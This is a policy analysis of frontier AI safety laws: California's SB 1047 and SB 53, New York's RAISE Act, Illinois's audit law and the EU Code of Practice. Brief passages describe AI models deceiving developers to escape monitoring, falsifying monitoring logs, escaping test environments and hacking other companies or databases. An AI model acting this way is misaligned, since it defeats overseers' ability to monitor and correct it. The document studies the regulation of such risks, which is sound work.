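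The ban makes outright lies risky, but it does little about statements that nobody outside the company can check. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see an unredacted protocol on request. SB 53 gives no such right, although the five-year rule preserves the evidence for a later lawsuit.

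### Who can blow the whistle

Reports from employees are one of the few ways the state can learn that a company is ignoring its framework. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would include someone who tests models for biological risks, but probably not a billing engineer who comes across an alarming test result. Late amendments also removed protection for contractors, though FPF's explainer still describes them as covered.

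A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. These provisions do not protect someone who goes to a journalist. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share the reports each quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

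The whistleblower protection is fairly strong for the employees it covers. An employee who faces retaliation can sue, ask for a temporary court order and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that reporting probably contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments for narrowing which employees qualify for protection. "Illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. But that law covers reports of lawbreaking, so the billing engineer would have much less protection when warning of a serious danger that broke no rule. There may be such dangers, because SB 53 lets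 companies write their own safety rules.

### Penalties, and what smaller developers owe

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The statute has no rule for counting violations. If a company skipped the same promised test for five models, a court would have to decide whether it had committed one violation or five.

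Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties:

| Duty under SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Smaller frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
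| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against covered employees | Yes | Yes |
| Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel | Yes | No |
| Face SB 53's civil penalty | Yes | No |

As the last row shows, the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that concealed an incident would break the law, but the Attorney General would have to seek a penalty under another California statute. Its employees could still sue over retaliation.

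Enforcement against large developers has a different weakness. The advocacy group ARI points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments. ARI expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) goes further and describes the law as providing merely "disclosure of intentions", which understates the duty to comply with the framework. ARI's criticism is more accurate, because an obligation has little effect if nobody can tell when a company breaks it.

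### Complying through federal rules

SB 53 lets developers meet its incident-reporting requirements by following federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rules complies with California's reporting requirements as long as it meets the federal ones, and violates California law if it doesn't.

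Under this arrangement, a developer that chose the federal route would be legally bound to follow federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary. The arrangement could also leave California less informed, since the federal rules need not require any report to the state. The option does not cover frameworks or transparency reports. As of September 2026, no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026).

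SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. It preempts any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Putting the law into practice

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53 and similar laws. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's early decisions will shape how it manages AI risk for years. The state has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and which incident reports need attention first. The statute leaves much of this open. For example, it requires a framework to describe the company's capability thresholds, but either a single paragraph or a 40-page technical account might qualify.

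The study calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says more should follow. It recommends that California improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also notes that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

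People close to the law's design wrote the study. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the working group's report, and Cuéllar contributed to both before moving to Anthropic. Their knowledge is useful for a guide to implementation, but their involvement makes the study's support for the basic approach less independent. SB 53 also gives officials few means of verification. They receive summaries and incident reports, but the statute does not let them inspect a laboratory or order a test.

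California began to address this gap in September 2026, when Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 establishes a system of independent organizations that can assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In the executive order that followed, Newsom asked experts to consider requiring independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must produce under SB 53.

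Another proposal under consideration at the time would have had independent third parties write the safety plans. In November, the Governor of California instead proposed baseline standards set by the state, along with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and state power to cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors. Under either proposal, developers would no longer be alone in writing the safety rules they have to follow.

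## What California gave up between SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 53 kept SB 1047's rule that a developer must publish a safety document and follow it. It left out nearly everything that would have let the state judge whether the document was good enough or stop a dangerous release. Much of that was lost with the veto. Lawmakers cut more from SB 53 in August and September 2025, including some provisions that had been in the bill for less than two months.

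### The two texts side by side

The table compares the bill that the California Legislature sent to Newsom in 2024 with the law he signed a year later.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | None; the findings mention "due care" | Dropped |
| Release ban | No release or internal use while an unreasonable risk remains | None | Dropped |
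| Shutdown ability | Required before training | None | Dropped |
| Pre-training protocol | Ready before training, with commitments an outsider could check | A framework on ten topics, with no link to the start of training | Weakened |
| Duty to follow the published document | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| State access to the unredacted document | On request | None | Dropped |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
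| Computing-cluster checks | Operators identify customers able to train a covered model | None | Dropped |
| State board | Nine members, who approve compute thresholds and audit rules | None; a state department recommends new definitions | Dropped |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Weakened, except in emergencies |
| Damage threshold | $500 million | More than $1 billion | Weakened |
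| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; also damages and injunctions | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors who work on critical risks | Only employees who work on critical risks | Weakened |
| Public report on each new model | None | Yes | New |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No separate report | Every three months, in confidence | New |
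| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Only where another state law applied | Yes | New |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 about violations that cause no harm. SB 1047's large penalties would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, so a company that skipped a promised test with neither result might have faced an injunction but probably no fine. Under SB 53, the same company can owe up to $1 million.

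The public also gains from the reports on new models that SB 53 requires. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep detailed records of their tests, but it would not have required them to publish a summary of the results with each release.

The gain on internal use is smaller than it appears in the table. SB 1047 would have required a developer to assess a model before using it internally, and to send the Attorney General a signed statement of the outcome within 30 days of first use. SB 53's summaries are more frequent and deal specifically with internal use, but they cover only the assessments a company has carried out.

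### The cuts of August and September 2025

SB 53 was at its strongest in mid-July 2025. Wiener had just added its transparency duties. At a hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 16 July, he agreed to strengthen them further. The bill then went to the Assembly's appropriations committee, which decides in private which bills may proceed.

According to the San Francisco Public Press, the bill emerged in a weaker form on 29 August, and a second round of amendments on 5 September made dozens of additions and deletions. Wiener's communications director said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who had wanted which change, Wiener's office said it was unable to answer. That makes it hard to know which cuts Newsom required before he would sign and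 which were concessions to companies.

The committee listed the main changes in its September analysis. The largest was the loss of independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, a date the committee chose because few qualified AI auditors existed. Each year an auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol and sent the Attorney General a short summary. The auditor would also have had to identify any part of the protocol that was too unclear to check for compliance. That requirement would have discouraged vague promises, and nothing in the enacted law replaces it.

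Lawmakers also loosened the instructions for writing the document. The July draft called for "specific detail", including the actions a developer would take if a model crossed each of its danger thresholds. The enacted law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" its thresholds and safeguards. The committee's list describes this as simplifying the disclosure requirements, but it greatly affects whether a framework binds anyone, because a developer can hardly break a commitment it never made about what to do at a threshold.

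One change made the law stronger. The July draft required developers to "write, implement" and publish their protocols. The California Legislature added "comply with" and listed a company's failure to follow its own framework among the violations that carry a penalty. A court might have read "implement" to require compliance anyway, but the enacted text is much less open to dispute.

The revenue threshold for the heaviest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. A company with $300 million in revenue would have needed a full safety protocol under the July draft, but now needs only a basic report on each frontier model. The enacted law is stricter for companies with less than $100 million in revenue. The July draft exempted them completely, but they must now report serious incidents if they train a frontier model. Lawmakers also dropped the Attorney General's power to update the definition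 of a large developer by regulation. The Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the legislature.

The committee says the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The $10 million maximum applied only to a company that knowingly created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and had done so before. A first violation of that kind carried a maximum of $1 million. Less serious violations carried maximums of $100,000 or $10,000, and a company could avoid the lowest penalty the first time by fixing the problem within 30 days.

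The enacted law sets a single maximum penalty of $1 million for all violations. The maximum therefore fell tenfold for the worst repeat offenders and rose a hundredfold for an accidental late filing. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error. Their worry seems exaggerated, because the penalty must reflect the severity of the violation.

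Companies pay SB 53's penalty for breaking one of the law's rules, so a developer whose model contributed to 50 deaths would owe no penalty if it had followed its framework and filed its reports. The San Francisco Public Press treated the penalty as a charge for causing a disaster when it calculated that $1 million for an event that kills or injures 50 people comes to $20,000 a life.

SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside specialists hired to attack a model and find its weaknesses. These specialists may see alarming results before anyone else outside the company.

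The definition of a reportable incident shrank in several ways:

- The July draft covered any theft of a model's weights. The enacted law covers a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury.
- The July draft covered a loss of control that damaged property. The enacted law requires death or bodily injury here as well.
- A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring now counts only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.
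- Developers no longer have to tell the state when a model first crosses one of their own danger thresholds.

The change on stolen weights is especially hard to defend, because the enacted law lets a company wait until somebody is hurt before reporting the theft. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. The state would want to know about the theft while it still had time to prepare for misuse.

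Finally, the July draft would have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers now send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how an unreleased model evades its overseers could help an attacker, but the July draft already allowed companies to redact material for security reasons.

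### A $600 million attack and a $2 billion attack

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to attack a regional power grid. The model gives them precise instructions that they could not have found elsewhere. The attack destroys $600 million of equipment but injures nobody. The developer spent $200 million on training compute and has enough revenue to be subject to SB 53's full duties.

Under SB 1047 this would have been a critical harm, because the target was critical infrastructure and the damage exceeded $500 million. The developer would have had 72 hours to report it to the Attorney General. The bill did not make developers automatically liable for whatever their models enabled, so to win a lawsuit the Attorney General would have had to prove that the developer broke one of its duties, for example by releasing the model without testing whether it could help attack a grid.

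If the state had won a case under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $20 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, punitive damages and an order restricting the model. If a whistleblower had revealed the danger before release, the state could have asked a court to block it.

The damage is below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, so the developer probably doesn't have to report the attack. A lawyer could argue that the model had posed a risk of much greater damage and that part of this risk came true, but the law's wording doesn't support that argument well. The Attorney General could still seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer had skipped a test its framework promised or had misled the public about the model's safety. If the developer had faithfully followed a weak framework, the state would have no case under SB 53.

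If the same attack caused $2 billion in damage, SB 1047's maximum penalty would still be $20 million, because it depends on the cost of training. But the damages the state could seek might be far higher.

The attack now meets SB 53's damage threshold but probably still falls outside the law, because the criminals, not the model, were in charge. The July draft would have covered it, because its list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". If the criminals had instead named a target and left the model to do the rest, the developer would have to report the attack within 15 days, but the largest penalty for a single violation would still be only 0.05% of the damage.

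In all these cases, the grid's owner could bring only an ordinary negligence claim against the developer. The owner would have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused its loss, even though criminals carried out the attack. SB 1047 would have given the owner more support for this claim, including published audit reports and perhaps a court's finding, in the state's own lawsuit, that the developer had failed to take reasonable care.

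### How much California lost

Critics say California gave up the enforceable core of SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection itself called SB 53's enforcement "much more lenient" in its September analysis. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, written just after the bill lost its audit requirement, described what remained as more "trust" than "verify". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local in September 2026 that under SB 1047 the state could already have been setting up mandatory audits. He said companies would also have had to take extra measures against losing control of their models. Illinois has since passed an audit requirement, but it doesn't take effect until 2028.

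The main reply is that negligence law already required developers to take reasonable care. SB 53 preserves that law by providing that its own duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". On this view, SB 1047's duty of care mostly repeated a rule that still applies, so California lost little by dropping it.

This argument is largely right about compensation, as the power grid example suggests, because only the Attorney General could have enforced SB 1047's safety duties. It is much less convincing about prevention, because a lawsuit after the harm can't replace an annual audit, a shutdown requirement or a ban on releasing a dangerous model.

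It is also uncertain how far a developer's existing duty extends to strangers whom criminals harm with its model. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), in *California SB 1047 watchdog or lapdog*, credited Wiener's original draft with establishing a duty of care for the first time. If they were right, SB 1047 would have helped settle a question that victims now have to litigate. Eleveld and Jaisimha, who founded the nonprofit Transparency Coalition, also thought lobbying had already ruined SB 1047 by August 2024. On that view, California gave up even more than the table shows.

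Woodside instead defended SB 53's transparency rules as "evidence-generating policy" that would help lawmakers decide what to regulate later, since nobody yet knows which harms AI will cause. This is a better argument for starting with disclosure than the appeal to negligence law. It is also a good argument against the August and September cuts, because the reports they removed, on stolen weights and newly crossed danger thresholds, are the kind of evidence later lawmakers would need.

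By 2025, SB 1047 was no longer a realistic option, because Newsom had vetoed it and would also decide on its successor, SB 53. The July draft of SB 53 is a fairer measure of what lawmakers could have kept. It had no duty of care or release ban either, but it would have given the state earlier warnings and, eventually, independent checks. It is unknown whether Newsom would have signed that draft. After the August amendments, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer he was about 75% confident that SB 53 would become law that month.

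Newsom has presented SB 53 as an achievement in its own right. In his signing statement, he wrote that California was protecting its residents while pressing the federal government to set national standards. A year later, his spokesperson Tara Gallegos responded to criticism of the veto by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law does little to support this claim, because its yearly review covers only the definitions of the models and companies it regulates. Newsom conceded more to his critics in his September 2026 executive order, which revived parts of SB 1047.

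Senator Scott Wiener's account of the two bills has changed with the circumstances. In 2024 his office called the veto of SB 1047 a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. While steering SB 53 through its final votes, he reassured a Republican colleague that it was "very light touch". By September 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked another company, he was defending SB 1047 again. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he told Mission Local, two months before he won election to Congress.

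Wiener also said he believed SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. He is probably right about the duty to report it, because that duty applied even if no one was hurt. But OpenAI could have argued that its models' behaviour did not demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm.

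## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit requirement

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, a month before Wiener added the main transparency duties to SB 53. At that point, the RAISE Act was more like SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, than SB 53, which he later signed. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if lawmakers rewrote it on California's model, though the bill's sponsors won some stricter terms. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that includes the annual audits California had dropped.

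### The bill that passed in June 2025

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, the same two tests as SB 1047. It also covered models made by distillation if their computing cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer uses a larger model to help train a smaller one with similar abilities.

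The duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A startup that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have had a frontier model but would not have counted as a large developer. The distillation rule therefore mainly affected companies that trained the largest models and also made smaller versions of them.

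The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed what would be a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. If a person misused the model, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable result, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. SB 1047 had required only that the model cause or materially enable the harm.

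Before deploying a model, a large developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol that explained in detail how it would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The testing had to cover whether the risk would grow if someone modified the model, combined it with other software, or ran it with more computing power. The last of these requirements partly addresses the criticism that compute thresholds ignore the computing power used to run a model.

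The developer also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency services division. Both could demand a version redacted only where federal law required it. The developer had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

Finally, the bill prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except for development, evaluation or legal compliance. SB 1047 had listed four factors for a court to weigh when judging a developer's care, but the New York bill gave no such guidance on when a risk became unreasonable.

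The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Unlike SB 1047's largest penalties, these did not require harm or an imminent threat. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction, which might have stopped a dangerous release.

The bill was milder than SB 1047 in other ways. Its duties began at deployment rather than before training, and it did not require a shutdown capability or checks on customers of computing clusters. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* shows that the first version, from March 2025, mentioned audit reports and had a section on employees' rights. Both were removed before the final vote.

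### What Hochul changed

New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after the legislature promised to amend it soon afterwards, an arrangement known as a chapter amendment. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she had first proposed replacing the entire bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. The sponsors refused at first, then won back a few of their terms.

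Hochul gave her reason in her signing message, writing that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). She wanted developers to publish frameworks with standardized criteria. She also wanted a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

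The complaint about specificity is partly fair. "Unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards" are open-ended terms, and a company could not have known in advance how a court would read them. But the final act specifies only the topics a framework must cover and lets companies decide what to do about each one, so it removed a vague standard without setting another outside standard in its place. The lack of specificity also does not explain why the maximum penalties fell by 90%.

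Hochul signed the amended text on 27 March 2026. The table compares it with the bill that passed in June 2025.

| Provision | June 2025 bill | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | A frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
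| Release at an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No rule |
| Safety document | A protocol describing reasonable protections against critical harm | A framework on ten topics, which the company must follow |
| State access to the fuller document | On request | No such right |
| Public report on each new model | None | Required |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | None | Every three months, in confidence |
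| Stolen model weights | Reportable if the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if the theft leads to death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Available | Not mentioned |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The amendment strengthened the law in some ways. The June bill required developers to "implement" their protocols, while the final act also requires them to "comply with" their frameworks and makes noncompliance punishable. The June bill banned false statements only when a company made them knowingly in documents the bill required. The final ban covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

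The switch from computing costs to revenue changed which companies the law covers. Suppose a new laboratory raises $2 billion from investors, spends $300 million training a model and earns $50 million a year. The June bill would have imposed all of its duties on that laboratory. The final act requires it to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but not to have a safety framework. City & State notes that the original test would also have covered Chinese developers with lower revenues if they had spent enough on training.

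The most important loss was the ban on unsafe releases. The enacted text does not replace it with a required warning in the developer's safety plan, although City & State described the compromise that way. The closest equivalent is that developers must summarize risk assessments in the transparency report.

Summaries written around the signing can mislead because the amended text was not yet law. A comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the original bill's $100 million spending test and figure of 100 deaths. Going by the dates, the stricter original took effect on 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed its replacement.

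### Where the final act goes further than California

Most of the final act copies SB 53, the law California passed in 2025. The two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical, but New York changed a few words that could matter. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the requirements identical.

California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A statement that a company takes biological risk seriously and tests where appropriate might describe an approach, but would hardly describe in detail how the company handles that risk. New York's Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a compliant document, so a very vague framework could itself be a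 violation. No court has yet decided how much detail is enough.

#### The 72-hour clock

New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. The trigger is also stricter. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to establish a reasonable belief that one has, so it can't delay the deadline by putting off that determination.

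Suppose engineers find evidence on a Monday that a model in everyday use has falsified the logs its developer uses to monitor it, in a way that points to a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. The company spends three weeks confirming what happened. In New York, the first evidence might support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, which would make the report due that Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the investigation ended, so its report would be due 36 days after the first signs.

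The early report can be short, and the developer may amend it as it learns more. But the shorter deadline applies to the same narrow list of incidents as California's law, which leaves out a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

#### An office that can make rules

The act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that regulates New York's banks and insurers. The office receives incident reports and quarterly summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. A developer needs the office's agreement to change the schedule for those summaries, whereas in California it only has to give notice.

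Like California, New York can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. Of the two states, only New York requires developers that choose this route to send the office a copy of each incident report when they send it to federal authorities.

The larger difference is that the New York office can adopt binding rules to implement the act, while California's agencies can mostly only recommend changes to their legislature. The New York State Senate text lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency, such as requirements to provide information about what happened after an incident, to provide plans and protocols for sharing information, or to send frameworks to the office.

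The office could use this power to close some gaps without a new law. For example, it could require a company to explain what it had fixed after an incident. The office is much less likely to have the power to set a minimum safety standard or prohibit a release, because the act's examples all concern information, and lawmakers had just removed a release ban from the bill. A company would have a good argument that such a rule exceeded the office's authority.

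The office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other governments, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help states that have no frontier AI law. From 2028 the office must also publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the act and anonymized information about incidents.

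#### Registration and ownership

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other important information changes. The statement lists the company's names and addresses and three people officials can contact.

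A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who held such a stake in the previous five years. A company that belongs to a publicly traded group must list only those who own at least half of it. The office must publish a list of registered developers, leaving out their contact details. The act has no such exclusion for owners, so the office may be able to publish those too.

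The act requires companies to register, not to obtain a license, so the office cannot reject a company because its models seem dangerous. If a company fails to register or gives false information, the office can, after a hearing, fine it $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of a company just over the threshold. The Attorney General might also be able to treat a missing statement as a failure to submit a required document, which carries a much larger penalty.

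#### Penalties and private lawsuits

New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, even for repeat violations. If a developer skipped a promised test for five models and a court counted five violations, it could owe up to $5 million in California and $13 million in New York.

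As in California, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents. The final act does not mention injunctions, but it preserves remedies under other laws, so the Attorney General might still be able to ask a court to stop a company's conduct.

Private individuals cannot sue over violations of the RAISE Act, nor could they have under the June bill. Someone injured in an attack that a model made possible could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, but the act expressly preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. The June bill already had almost the same clause, although Berman and Oberfield present it as something Hochul wanted in order to soften companies' liability.

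Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, so an employee who reports a company for ignoring its framework has to rely on general employment law. This makes the rest of the act harder to enforce, because the office has no express power to inspect a laboratory and outsiders may never learn that a company skipped a test.

When the deal was announced, Gounardes called the law the strongest in the country. Bores said, more modestly, that New York had shown SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Bores's claim is easier to defend because New York's law gives the state better information sooner and more scope to ask for information later, but like California's, it lets each company decide how safe a model must be before release.

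### Preparing for January 2027

The new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. The announcement came after AI agents escaped from developers' test environments and hacked other companies. Hochul said the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch".

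According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules yet, so for now companies can rely only on the statute to judge how much detail a framework needs or when they have enough evidence for a "reasonable belief".

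On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) describes a broad role that includes investigating potential harms and developing policy. The unit will also work on data privacy, digital scams and online safety (James, *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, 2026), so its staff will divide their time between frontier models and more familiar problems.

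James's office has tried to make up for some of the missing protection for employees. In September it issued an alert about a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. The portal doesn't give workers a right to sue an employer that punishes them for reporting.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with the same maximum penalties as New York's law. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of each large developer, which Illinois was the first state to require. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not begin until 2028. Audits would have begun two years later than that under the July 2025 draft of SB 53.

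Finding good auditors may be difficult. An auditor of a frontier developer has to know how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and much of that expertise is inside the companies. Someone who recently worked for a developer, or hopes to, may be reluctant to criticize it. Financial auditing has a similar problem when an accounting firm depends on a client for future business. California's new registry of AI auditors, with its standards for their independence, could help other states too.

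An audit's findings depend on the standard the auditor applies. SB 1047 would have required an auditor to check compliance with the bill, including the developer's duty to take reasonable care. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have had the auditor check only whether the developer had substantially followed its own protocol. A company that perfectly followed a weak protocol would therefore have passed an audit under the SB 53 draft, but an auditor under SB 1047 could have criticized it for the protocol's weakness.

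Suppose two developers release equally capable models. The first promises to run ten tests before every release to check whether its model can help with biological weapons, but runs nine. The second promises to "consider appropriate testing", holds a meeting about it, and runs two. If auditors compare each company only with its own framework, they will find that only the first broke its promise, even though it tested its model far more.

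Such an audit therefore tests consistency much more than safety. It can still be useful, because an auditor who can read the test records and interview staff could find out within days whether a promised test took place. That would provide the systematic check that the advocacy group ARI found missing from SB 53.

How much an auditor has to judge safety, rather than just consistency with the developer's framework, also depends on what the framework promises. If it promises "strong" protections against theft of the model's weights, the auditor has to judge whether the protections are strong, which is partly a judgement about safety. If it promises a yearly review by the security team, the auditor only has to confirm that the review took place. Precise promises make the audit more reliable but leave a capable auditor less room to examine whether the safeguards work.

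Annual audits may lead companies to promise less. They make broken commitments more likely to be discovered, which gives developers another reason to remove demanding commitments from their frameworks before the audit. California's July 2025 draft would have required auditors to flag unclear passages. This would have exposed vague wording, but not clear commitments that were far too weak.

An audit would test safety only if the legislature gave the auditor a standard that the company did not write. The legislature could set minimum tests for dangerous capabilities, or ask the auditor to judge whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The second option would revive the dispute over "unreasonable risk" that Newsom and Hochul both avoided, though an auditor instead of a court would make the first judgement. Even then, an annual audit could come months after a dangerous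 model's release unless the law also required one beforehand.

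## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act requires the companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and a regulator can decide that a company has not done enough. A separate Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet these requirements. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way.

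### Binding duties in the AI Act

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that develops one and offers it in the EU. The provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

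The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must be able to spread at scale and significantly affect the EU, for example by harming public health, security or fundamental rights. Under Article 55, a company whose model poses systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model, including through deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks;
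- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it with adequate cybersecurity.

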